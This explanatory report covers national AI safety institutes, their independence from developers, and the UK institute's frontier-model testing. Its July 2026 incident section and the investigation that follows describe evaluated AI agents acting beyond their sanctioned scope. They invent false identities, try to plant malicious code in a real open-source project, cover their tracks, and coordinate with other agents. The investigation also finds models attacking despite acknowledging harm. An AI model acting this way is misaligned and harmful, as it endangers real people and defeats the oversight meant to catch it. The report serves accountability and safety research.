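# National AI safety institutes: their mandates, their role in setting standards, and their independence from the developers who advise them

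## What a national AI safety institute is, and what independence means for one

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests the most advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises on how to reduce them. The United Kingdom announced the first in late October 2023, and the United States followed within a week. By October 2026 at least ten jurisdictions had set up or announced one, or had a body doing similar work under another title. All of them are still commonly called AI safety institutes, although several have dropped "safety" from their names.

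An institute mainly carries out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluation before a model's release is usually called pre-deployment testing. The models belong to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most institutes cannot compel these companies to do anything, so they rely on voluntary access agreements, which are non-binding arrangements that let an institute test a developer's models. They also draw on the companies for technical knowledge and sometimes for staff. Institutes therefore need the cooperation of the firms whose products they examine, which raises the question of how independent they are.

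### Why governments wanted to test for themselves

In 2023 most testing of frontier models took place inside the companies that made them. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, used this to argue for a public institute. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said the country should not rely on developers "marking their own homework", since they compete to build the best models quickest and do not always understand what those models could become capable of. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

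The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that ministers presented to Parliament that November, made the case in more detail. It said that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results of companies' in-house tests. It also said that companies lacked the very sensitive knowledge needed for tests that touch on national security, and that officials could not write effective rules for a technology they did not understand. The paper gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

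Sunak argued against early regulation by asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood, and he offered testing capacity inside government instead. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), called this view of current knowledge overly bleak and said it ignored a great deal of existing research on how AI works and what harm it does. Because Britain built an institute before it had a law, the institute's access to models depended on the developers' goodwill.

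### From Bletchley to Seoul

In April 2023 Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States launched its own institute at the same summit, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. According to Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023), the American institute was to evaluate advanced models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and provide test beds for researchers, in support of an executive order President Biden had issued two days earlier. Industry was part of the plan from the start. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told the summit that government could not do the work alone and that the private sector "must step up",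 as Rappler reported.

On the second day of the summit, ten countries and the European Union met ten companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they accepted the need for rigorous assessment of new models before and after deployment, and a growing role for governments in seeing that external evaluations happen. The governments also planned to explore secondments (temporary loans of staff) and to develop shared standards "in due course". The UK government's summary of the summit (2023) described the outcome as an agreement to "state-led testing" before release. That phrase suggests more authority than the states had. Bracknell News reported at the time that the agreement was voluntary, and that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably follow.

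The same eleven governments met again at the Seoul summit and on 21 May 2024 endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They stated an ambition to form an international network, and they commended public or government-backed institutions that facilitate "research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The "and/or" wording covered bodies that run no tests of their own, and it did not exclude regulators.

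### The first wave, and what became of it

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the standard description of the early institutes. It identifies seven jurisdictions with something like an institute and groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a cluster with a common design. Each was part of government, focused on technical work, and dealt with the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general. None had regulatory powers, which Araujo and colleagues regard as mostly an advantage because a small expert body without such powers avoids heavy procedure and political fights.

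By one account, AI safety institutes have three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research covers new ways of testing models and making them safer. Work on standards turns the results into guidelines and protocols that others can follow. Cooperation links governments, companies and academics, at home and abroad. All three involve evaluation. The institutes differed a good deal in how much of this work they did. By October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial evaluation work. The American one had detailed plans, $10 million and around a dozen staff. The Japanese one had said that it would draw on the work of others and conduct no research and development itself.

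Araujo and colleagues also report three criticisms of the institutes. The first is that their focus is too narrow. Some researchers argue that developers can game benchmarks, and that testing a model in isolation shows little about its effects in a hospital or a school, while other critics think that attention to safety makes a country less competitive. The second is duplication, since standards organisations already exist and several institutes may run much the same tests. The third is that the institutes' closeness to industry, though it had been productive, might affect their impartiality.

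Two years later the description fits less well. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the government renamed it again in October 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Araujo and colleagues had thought that a second wave of institutes, perhaps led by France, might turn towards innovation, but the American institute, one of the original three, did so too. Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia founded or announced institutes between November 2024 and November 2025, with mandates that vary widely.

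### Institutes, regulators, standards organisations and private evaluators

People often confuse a national AI safety institute with related bodies. The clearest differences are in what each body produces and what a developer risks by ignoring it.

| Body | Main product | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Test results, research, draft methods, advice | Usually no legal consequence |
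| Regulator | Binding decisions under a law | Orders, fines or other penalties |
| Standards organisation | Agreed written specifications | No consequence, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| Private evaluator | Test results for a client or the public | No legal consequence |

The British institute's founding paper says that the institute "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), work more slowly than an institute because their procedures have to be open and inclusive, but an institute can supply them with expertise and tested methods. Private evaluators, some of them non-profits, may be as skilled as an institute, but they lack the state's classified information and influence. Araujo and colleagues suspect that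 this influence helps an institute negotiate access, because a company that refuses a government body risks stricter enforcement later.

In practice, the roles of safety institute, regulator and standards body sometimes overlap. The European Union's AI Office does much of what an institute does and also enforces a law. The American institute is part of a standards agency, whereas in Britain a separate AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, took on standard setting.

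A hypothetical example shows how a test method, a voluntary standard and a legal requirement differ. Suppose evaluators want to measure how easily a user can "jailbreak" a model, that is, word a request so that the model's safeguards fail. They write 500 requests for help with a cyberattack, fix the number of attempts for each, and set rules for deciding whether an answer counts as real help. Together these form a test method, which anyone with access to the model can use. It might show that the safeguards fail on 8 per cent of the requests, but that result doesn't oblige anyone to do anything.

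Suppose a standards organisation publishes a recommendation that developers run this test before every release and bring the failure rate below 5 per cent. This is a voluntary standard. A company may advertise that it follows the standard, or a large customer may demand it in a contract, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. If a parliament then bans the release of any model that fails on more than 5 per cent of the requests, and lets a regulator fine offenders, the test becomes part of a legal requirement.

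There are steps in between. An institute may issue responsible-use guidance, which is non-binding advice to organisations that deploy or use AI. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but Araujo and colleagues explain that a company that doesn't sign it must prove by more burdensome means that it complies with the law. The example also shows why independence matters even for a body without powers. Whoever chose the 500 requests and the scoring rules settled much of what a later law would require, and few legislators will revisit those choices.

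### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

Much of the careful thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where companies pay for research on the products they sell. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement of a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the welfare of patients. The secondary interest is typically money, but can also be promotion, recognition or favours to friends.

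The scheme also applies to public bodies. *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions*, an article on French case law, counts the duties of public office among the primary interests. For an official who evaluates AI models, the primary interest would be giving an accurate account of their risks. Shares in a developer and the hope of a job there would be secondary interests.

Thompson insists that a conflict of interest lies in a person's circumstances and exists whether or not the person acts on it. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if she shows no bias and correctly reports that its new model is dangerous. If she softened the report to protect her shares, she would commit a different and more serious offence. Rules address the risk of bias because outsiders can rarely see motives, and even people able to judge a decision may be able to do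 so only after the damage is done. The person with the conflict may not recognise the motive either. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* cites research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions, and that people may not be aware of the influence.

Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. According to Thompson, undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the professional has more discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. At least two of these factors are a problem in AI evaluation. Evaluators have wide discretion because their methods are new. Independent review is also hard. techUK (2024) reported that the British institute would keep the details of its methods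 confidential to prevent manipulation, which is a good reason but makes the work harder for outsiders to check.

Thompson describes three remedies, usually best in combination:

- Disclosure tells those affected about the interest. It is seldom enough alone, since they may be unable to act on the information, and it can even make people more trusting when they should be wary.
- Management limits the conflicted person's part in the work or puts an independent body over it.
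- Prohibition keeps the person out of the activity altogether. Recusal, in which someone withdraws from a particular matter, is a narrow form of it.

Thompson's example of a prohibition is a rule that no employee of a drug's manufacturer may sit on the committee that writes guidelines for that drug. AI institutes face a similar choice whenever they give a company an advisory position, a recognised role in which the company or its employee advises a public body but does not make its decisions. However, Thompson accepts that the discoverer of a treatment may have to help design its trial because nobody else knows enough, and developers can make the same argument about their models.

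Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, is broader than a conflict of interest and develops more slowly. It can happen even when no official holds shares or has a job offer, because officials who get most of their information from one industry may come to see problems as that industry sees them. Evidence of capture has to come from a pattern of decisions over time, whereas a list of interests can establish a conflict of interest.

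The term "regulatory capture" fits an institute imperfectly, because an institute doesn't regulate anyone. But an industry can still benefit from influencing which risks an institute tests and how it words a guideline. Araujo and colleagues also report a concern that friendly voluntary arrangements may make a government less willing to regulate effectively. They think a government institute is less likely to be captured than an industry-led body, and they recommend transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies. They also concede that a single agency with both the expertise and the regulatory powers might write technically sounder rules.

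### Five respects in which an institute can be independent

An institute can be independent in some respects but not in others. Five respects affect its judgement: money, people, access to models, freedom to publish, and political control.

The early institutes were largely independent of the developers financially, because taxpayers funded them. The British government promised to maintain the taskforce's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Public funding does not guarantee independence, though, because an institute with $10 million and a dozen staff will be tempted to borrow from companies what it cannot afford to buy.

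Staff are harder to separate from developers. The British founding paper foresaw secondments from companies and thanked those that had already offered staff. The secondments were meant to keep the institute in touch with developments at the frontier. The risk is the one Thompson describes, with the secondary interest coming from a past or future employer.

An institute depends on developers most plainly for access to their models. The same paper acknowledged that the institute's research and evaluations would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", and for this the institute was relying on a pledge the companies had made to the earlier taskforce. A developer that can refuse access can also bargain over which version of a model the institute sees, and for how long. Developers' fear of later enforcement gives an institute some leverage, but less when ministers have said they are in no hurry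 to legislate.

Others can learn what an institute's tests found only if it is free to publish the results. According to techUK, the British institute planned to publish selected portions of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security material. Withholding proprietary material protects companies, while the national-security restriction protects the state. Both can be legitimate, but readers of the published results cannot easily tell what was withheld or for whose benefit.

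An institute that takes no money from companies and employs nobody with ties to them can still be under political control if it depends on ministers for its remit and budget. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; the government's current page for the AI Security Institute places it in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. In the United States, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* states that the institute was created "at the direction of President Biden", and the next administration gave it a new name and mission within five months of taking office. Ministers also have reasons to please developers. In the speech announcing the British institute, Sunak praised Britain's tax regime for investors and said that leadership in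 safe AI would attract more of the industry's jobs and investment.

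## The United Kingdom: a research institute that tests models by agreement

Britain's institute has tested frontier models for longer than any other national body, although it has no legal right of access to them. It began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, then became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI). For most of that time, the leading developers gave it their models before release. In September 2026 one of them did not, which led to a dispute involving both the company and the American government.

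### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’* (2025), a press report, adds that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

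The same report links the change to diplomacy. That week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an AI declaration that about sixty countries approved at a summit in Paris. Officials described the government's recent moves on AI as part of a wider strategy, as the Trump administration was starting a trade war with China and the European Union. If this account is right, ministers changed the institute's remit partly to suit an ally, a form of political control over its agenda that does not depend on pressure from developers.

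The institute's work changed less than its name. It had been measuring what models can do in cyberattacks since 2023, so much of its security research was already under way. It also continued to support research that few people would call security research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research into alignment (making AI systems behave as their designers intend). In October 2026 AISI's home page still prominently featured its study of how chatbots persuade people.

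### Budget, legal basis and department

Cronicaweb gave the institute's budget in early 2025 as £50 million, and it has probably grown somewhat since. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, puts the American institute's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million for Britain. The government's Budget that autumn added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives no separate figure for the institute. The package also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

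Taxpayers fund the institute's tests, but developers have contributed to one of its other programmes, the Alignment Project. The project started with more than £15 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, alongside the Canadian institute, research funders and charities. The institute leads the project, and outside researchers receive the money. Anthropic therefore supports a fund run by the body that examines its models, though it doesn't pay for the examinations themselves. This gives the institute a modest reason to stay on good terms with the company.

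The institute employs specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make models fail, and has recruited leadership from the intelligence services. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* (2025) reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had become interim director that autumn. By 30 November 2026 the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

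The institute is legally a directorate, a division of a government department, with no founding statute and no powers of its own. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece from within the party, complained in December 2025 that the government had not introduced a bill, and proposed the institute as the future regulator. Almost a year later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking the companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by the institute.

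Sources disagree about which department the institute belongs to, mainly because it moved in the middle of 2026. Until July it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 21 July Burnham, who had just taken office, abolished that department and moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, at the centre of government. Some press reports still named the science department in August, as did the institute's own website at the end of November. But in September a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered for the institute, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* (2026) shows. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, also gained a seat at the Cabinet table. The institute is therefore closer to the prime minister, which may help it to be heard but leaves it more exposed to his priorities.

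### What the agreements promise and leave open

AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and aimed at helping governments understand the risks of AI and helping the developers make their systems more secure. Both companies gave the institute what it calls "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that they do not make public. The institute also has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, which the institute's website presents as an expansion of an existing partnership.

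As a trusted tester, the institute can have a developer's cyber classifiers switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot. These classifiers detect and block requests for help with hacking. Testing with them off comes closer to showing what the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards, whereas testing with them on measures the model and its safeguards together.

None of this obliges a developer to supply its next model in time for the findings to matter. The institute's account of its collaborations also leaves open whether a developer may read a report before publication, ask for changes, or stop it. Developers clearly see some findings first. If testers discover a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it before the company fixes it would help attackers. This justifies telling the company about a technical weakness early and waiting for a fix before publishing,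 but not giving the company a say in the conclusions. Without a published rule that separates the two, outsiders have to judge from individual cases.

### One test, from access to publication

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* (2026) reports that the institute had early access. The institute's researchers gave the model two kinds of task. Short "capture-the-flag" challenges each test a particular skill by asking the model to find and exploit a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden item. Cyber range tasks require the model to combine many skills over a long operation in a simulated computer network.

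The institute's best-known range is "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A long test like this helps the institute assess autonomy, because a model that passes many short challenges can still fail a long task.

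Researchers connect the model to software that lets it issue commands and read the results, which turns it into an agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps. They give the agent a goal and standard security-testing tools, then leave it to work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so an agent gets credit for partial progress. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. No model can process a record that long at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction.

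Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete the range, succeeding in two of ten attempts according to the first reports.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved further into training, completed the range in six out of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 now completed it in three out of ten. The later Mythos checkpoint also solved the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an attack on an industrial control system, in three out of ten attempts. The version tested in April had failed to solve it.

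With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would show a gap as large as three successes versus six more than a third of the time. The change from two to three for GPT-5.5 is therefore very weak evidence of improvement. Stronger evidence that the later checkpoint was better comes from the second range, where it succeeded three times and the earlier one never did. The difference is also a practical argument for continued access, because the institute would have understated the model's abilities if it had tested only the April version.

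The institute acknowledged that the range has no defenders, few of the security tools that real companies use, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network. The result is therefore evidence about small, poorly protected networks that an attacker has already entered, and much weaker evidence about a well-defended bank. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the scores may understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do with the model.

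Both the institute's researchers and a minister, Narayan, announced the results to the public. City AM reported that Narayan called Mythos Preview the most capable model the institute had evaluated for cyber, and said the government had acted on the findings. He first said the model had completed the institute's cyber range in full, and later added that the range simulated a corporate network. The institute's post included a list of limits, so it gave readers a better basis for judging the result than the minister's announcement did.

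### The incident of July 2026

In July the institute's own testing went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its researchers were comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had given the agents access to the open internet so the agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. On the morning of 28 July the security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

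An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may inspect and propose changes to. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

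Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Their review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

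Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, so the difference in the number of runs doesn't explain the gap between them. But the 17 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity, so they are not 17 independent signs of how often the model misbehaves. The institute said it could not yet estimate how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

The institute accepted much of the blame. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. These errors don't fully explain the agent's behavior, because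 in some runs it did the same thing even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей* (2026), a Russian account based on Reuters, reports that Anthropic responded by thanking the institute, confirming that its model had created the false identities, and calling for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely. OpenAI said both of its agent's actions amounted to accessing the internet in ways the instructions prohibited.

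The institute promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. It also searched past evaluations for cases it might have missed, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

The institute was in an awkward position as a judge of the incident because it had an interest in finding the model, rather than its own test design, at fault. Anthropic had the opposite interest. An independent review would help, and the institute said in August that it intended to work on one with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In October it was giving METR the transcripts.

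### The investigation of 23 October

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", which suggested that it took them for characters in the exercise. Six of the institute's researchers then tested whether that belief explained the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

They took the compaction summary (the condensed record from which the model would continue) from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model carry on with the task, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world, or asked it directly whether the attack was within scope and would harm anyone.

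With about four insertions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but even with sixteen, it kept attacking in every sample the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So the model usually obeyed an explicit prohibition, but evidence that a person would be harmed was not enough to stop it.

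A mistaken belief that the target was simulated therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues favour what they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue instead of weighing the evidence. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them pointed towards the maintainer being simulated.

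Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of this mismatch between statements and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning more often raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which may partly explain its restraint. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised simulations too readily for the results to be reliable.

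Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from a particular point in the transcript, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. Those figures alone suggest that the fault is peculiar to Mythos 5, while the institute's results suggest a weakness that several current models share to different degrees. Both can be correct because the experiments differed, but a government would draw different lessons from them about what to worry about.

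The two organisations also differed in emphasis on monitoring. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues cited a separate incident in Anthropic's own testing, in which the company concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The incidents were different, and the monitors may have been too, but the institute concluded that motivated reasoning could weaken the oversight on which safe use of such models depends.

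The October publications were two separate analyses, although Kumari calls them a joint review. The institute and Anthropic shared and discussed findings as they worked, so in this case the developer knew of findings before publication. They agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. The terms, as the institute describes them, governed access to the transcripts but did not cover approval of the text.

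### What an unfavourable finding shows

AISI had also published critical findings before the October investigation. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

These publications are some evidence of the institute's independence from the industry. Within a month, it published critical findings about the newest model of one major developer and a restricted model of another, which a mere extension of the industry would probably not have done. It named the models, described their behaviour plainly, and in the October report extended the criticism to products other than the one that had caused the incident. It also disclosed enough of its method for readers to challenge it.

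The evidence is limited, however, because readers cannot tell what the institute withheld. If it softened or dropped one report in five, the other four would look just as frank. A list of completed evaluations, with a reason for each one withheld, would help readers judge this more than additional candid reports would.

An unfavourable finding can also be welcome to the company concerned. The institute's April report that Mythos Preview could complete its simulated attack showed that the model was dangerous, but it also showed that the model was remarkably capable and supported Anthropic's decision to restrict it. The October finding was less flattering because it concerned the model's conduct and judgement. But the institute had tested Mythos 5 in a form that Anthropic did not sell to the general public, and the company had joined in the investigation. A harder test of the institute's independence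 would be publishing a conclusion that a developer had asked it to change, or one that might delay a profitable release. Neither the September nor the October publication is known to have been such a case.

Even if the institute publishes its findings independently, it may not be independent in choosing what to test. It can report honestly on the models it receives and still have no recourse when a developer doesn't provide one.

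### The Mythos 5.1 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The company had declined to submit the model to the British institute while giving similar American organisations access, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

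On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the House of Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but might also help keep the country safe. His answer, as quoted by LBC, did not mention access. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release the week before. OpenAI had therefore provided its newest model at about the same time that Anthropic withheld one.

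In a letter published in September and quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* (2026), the institute said Anthropic had made clear when it released Mythos 5.1 that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The institute added that it spoke daily with its industry partners and had long-standing arrangements for testing their models. It thus confirmed that it lacked the model and presented the decision as part of a wider Anthropic policy, but did not explain that policy.

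Part of the explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report and what followed. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day.

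The evidence doesn't quite establish that the White House kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain. Anthropic made the decision on 1 September and announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" while the company worked with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. This suggests official involvement from the start. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, but the public accounts do not include the date the company received it, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company may have been complying with a request already made or anticipating one.

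Anthropic had good reason to be cautious. In June the American government had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A company with that experience might treat a request almost as an order. Formally, though, Anthropic was free to refuse, and it remains responsible for its decision. The American government is responsible for making the request and for having shown in June what it could do to a company that displeased it.

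Anthropic withheld the model four weeks after the institute disclosed what Mythos 5 did in its tests, but the known facts do not fit well with another suspicion, that the company was punishing the institute for an embarrassing report. Anthropic kept the model from every organisation outside the United States, which it did not need to do to punish one of them, and it continued to work with the institute on the October investigation. If the company had been punishing the institute, that would be a serious threat to the institute's freedom to publish.

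OpenAI's conduct also complicates the American explanation. If the policy covered every new frontier model, it should have covered GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested before release. The policy may have allowed this because American testers had already finished, or officials may have applied it unevenly. The request reportedly concerned the order of testing, not a permanent ban, but even a delay can defeat the purpose of pre-deployment testing, because findings that arrive after release cannot influence the decision to release.

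On 12 October Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had worked with Washington and the developers in the previous weeks to retain access to the most powerful models before release. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Indian Express noted that the announcement did not specify all the models under test. Headlines nonetheless presented the dispute as settled. Asked how durable the access was, Narayan said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

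The institute eventually got to use Mythos 5.1. Järviniemi and colleagues include it among the six models that attacked while acknowledging the harm, and they had access to its full reasoning, with the classifiers switched off. Britain was therefore excluded only temporarily, but it lost the chance to examine the model before Anthropic's partners began using it.

The episode weakens Araujo and colleagues' argument that the threat of stricter enforcement helps a government body negotiate access. Britain had no frontier AI law to enforce and none close to passing, whereas the American government had recently shown that it could stop a company's exports. When the two governments wanted different things, Anthropic had more to fear from its own. A British law might have changed that calculation a little, but it could not have removed the conflict, because a company can hardly obey both a British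 duty to submit a model and an American ban on exporting it.

### From test results to standards

The British institute has mostly left standards to others, but in late 2026 Prime Minister Burnham gave it a larger role. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and cited a letter from the institute's directors. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the directors' warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". They also wrote, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

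Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on principles for keeping AI under human control, including independent expert checks on how developers manage their risks. His office said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the group's next meeting, in Miami, and that he had asked the companies to work with the institute on those standards. Two days before the announcement, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress and what governments should do.

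Such consultation is reasonable, because a standard that ignores how companies build and test models will probably fail. But it also gives developers a chance to influence the rules for checking their own work, through an institute that needs their models to do its job. Downing Street's statement leaves open whether developers will comment on the institute's drafts or help write them.

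## The United States: a standards centre whose mandate keeps changing

The American institute has worked on standards from the start, whereas the British one took them up only recently. The US government set it up inside NIST, an agency that specialises in measurement and voluntary standards, and it has stayed there under two presidents and three names. It has never had the power to compel developers, but its stated mission and the officials who direct its work have changed. By November 2026 its staff were reportedly answering to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research on how models perform.

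### Why the institute is part of NIST

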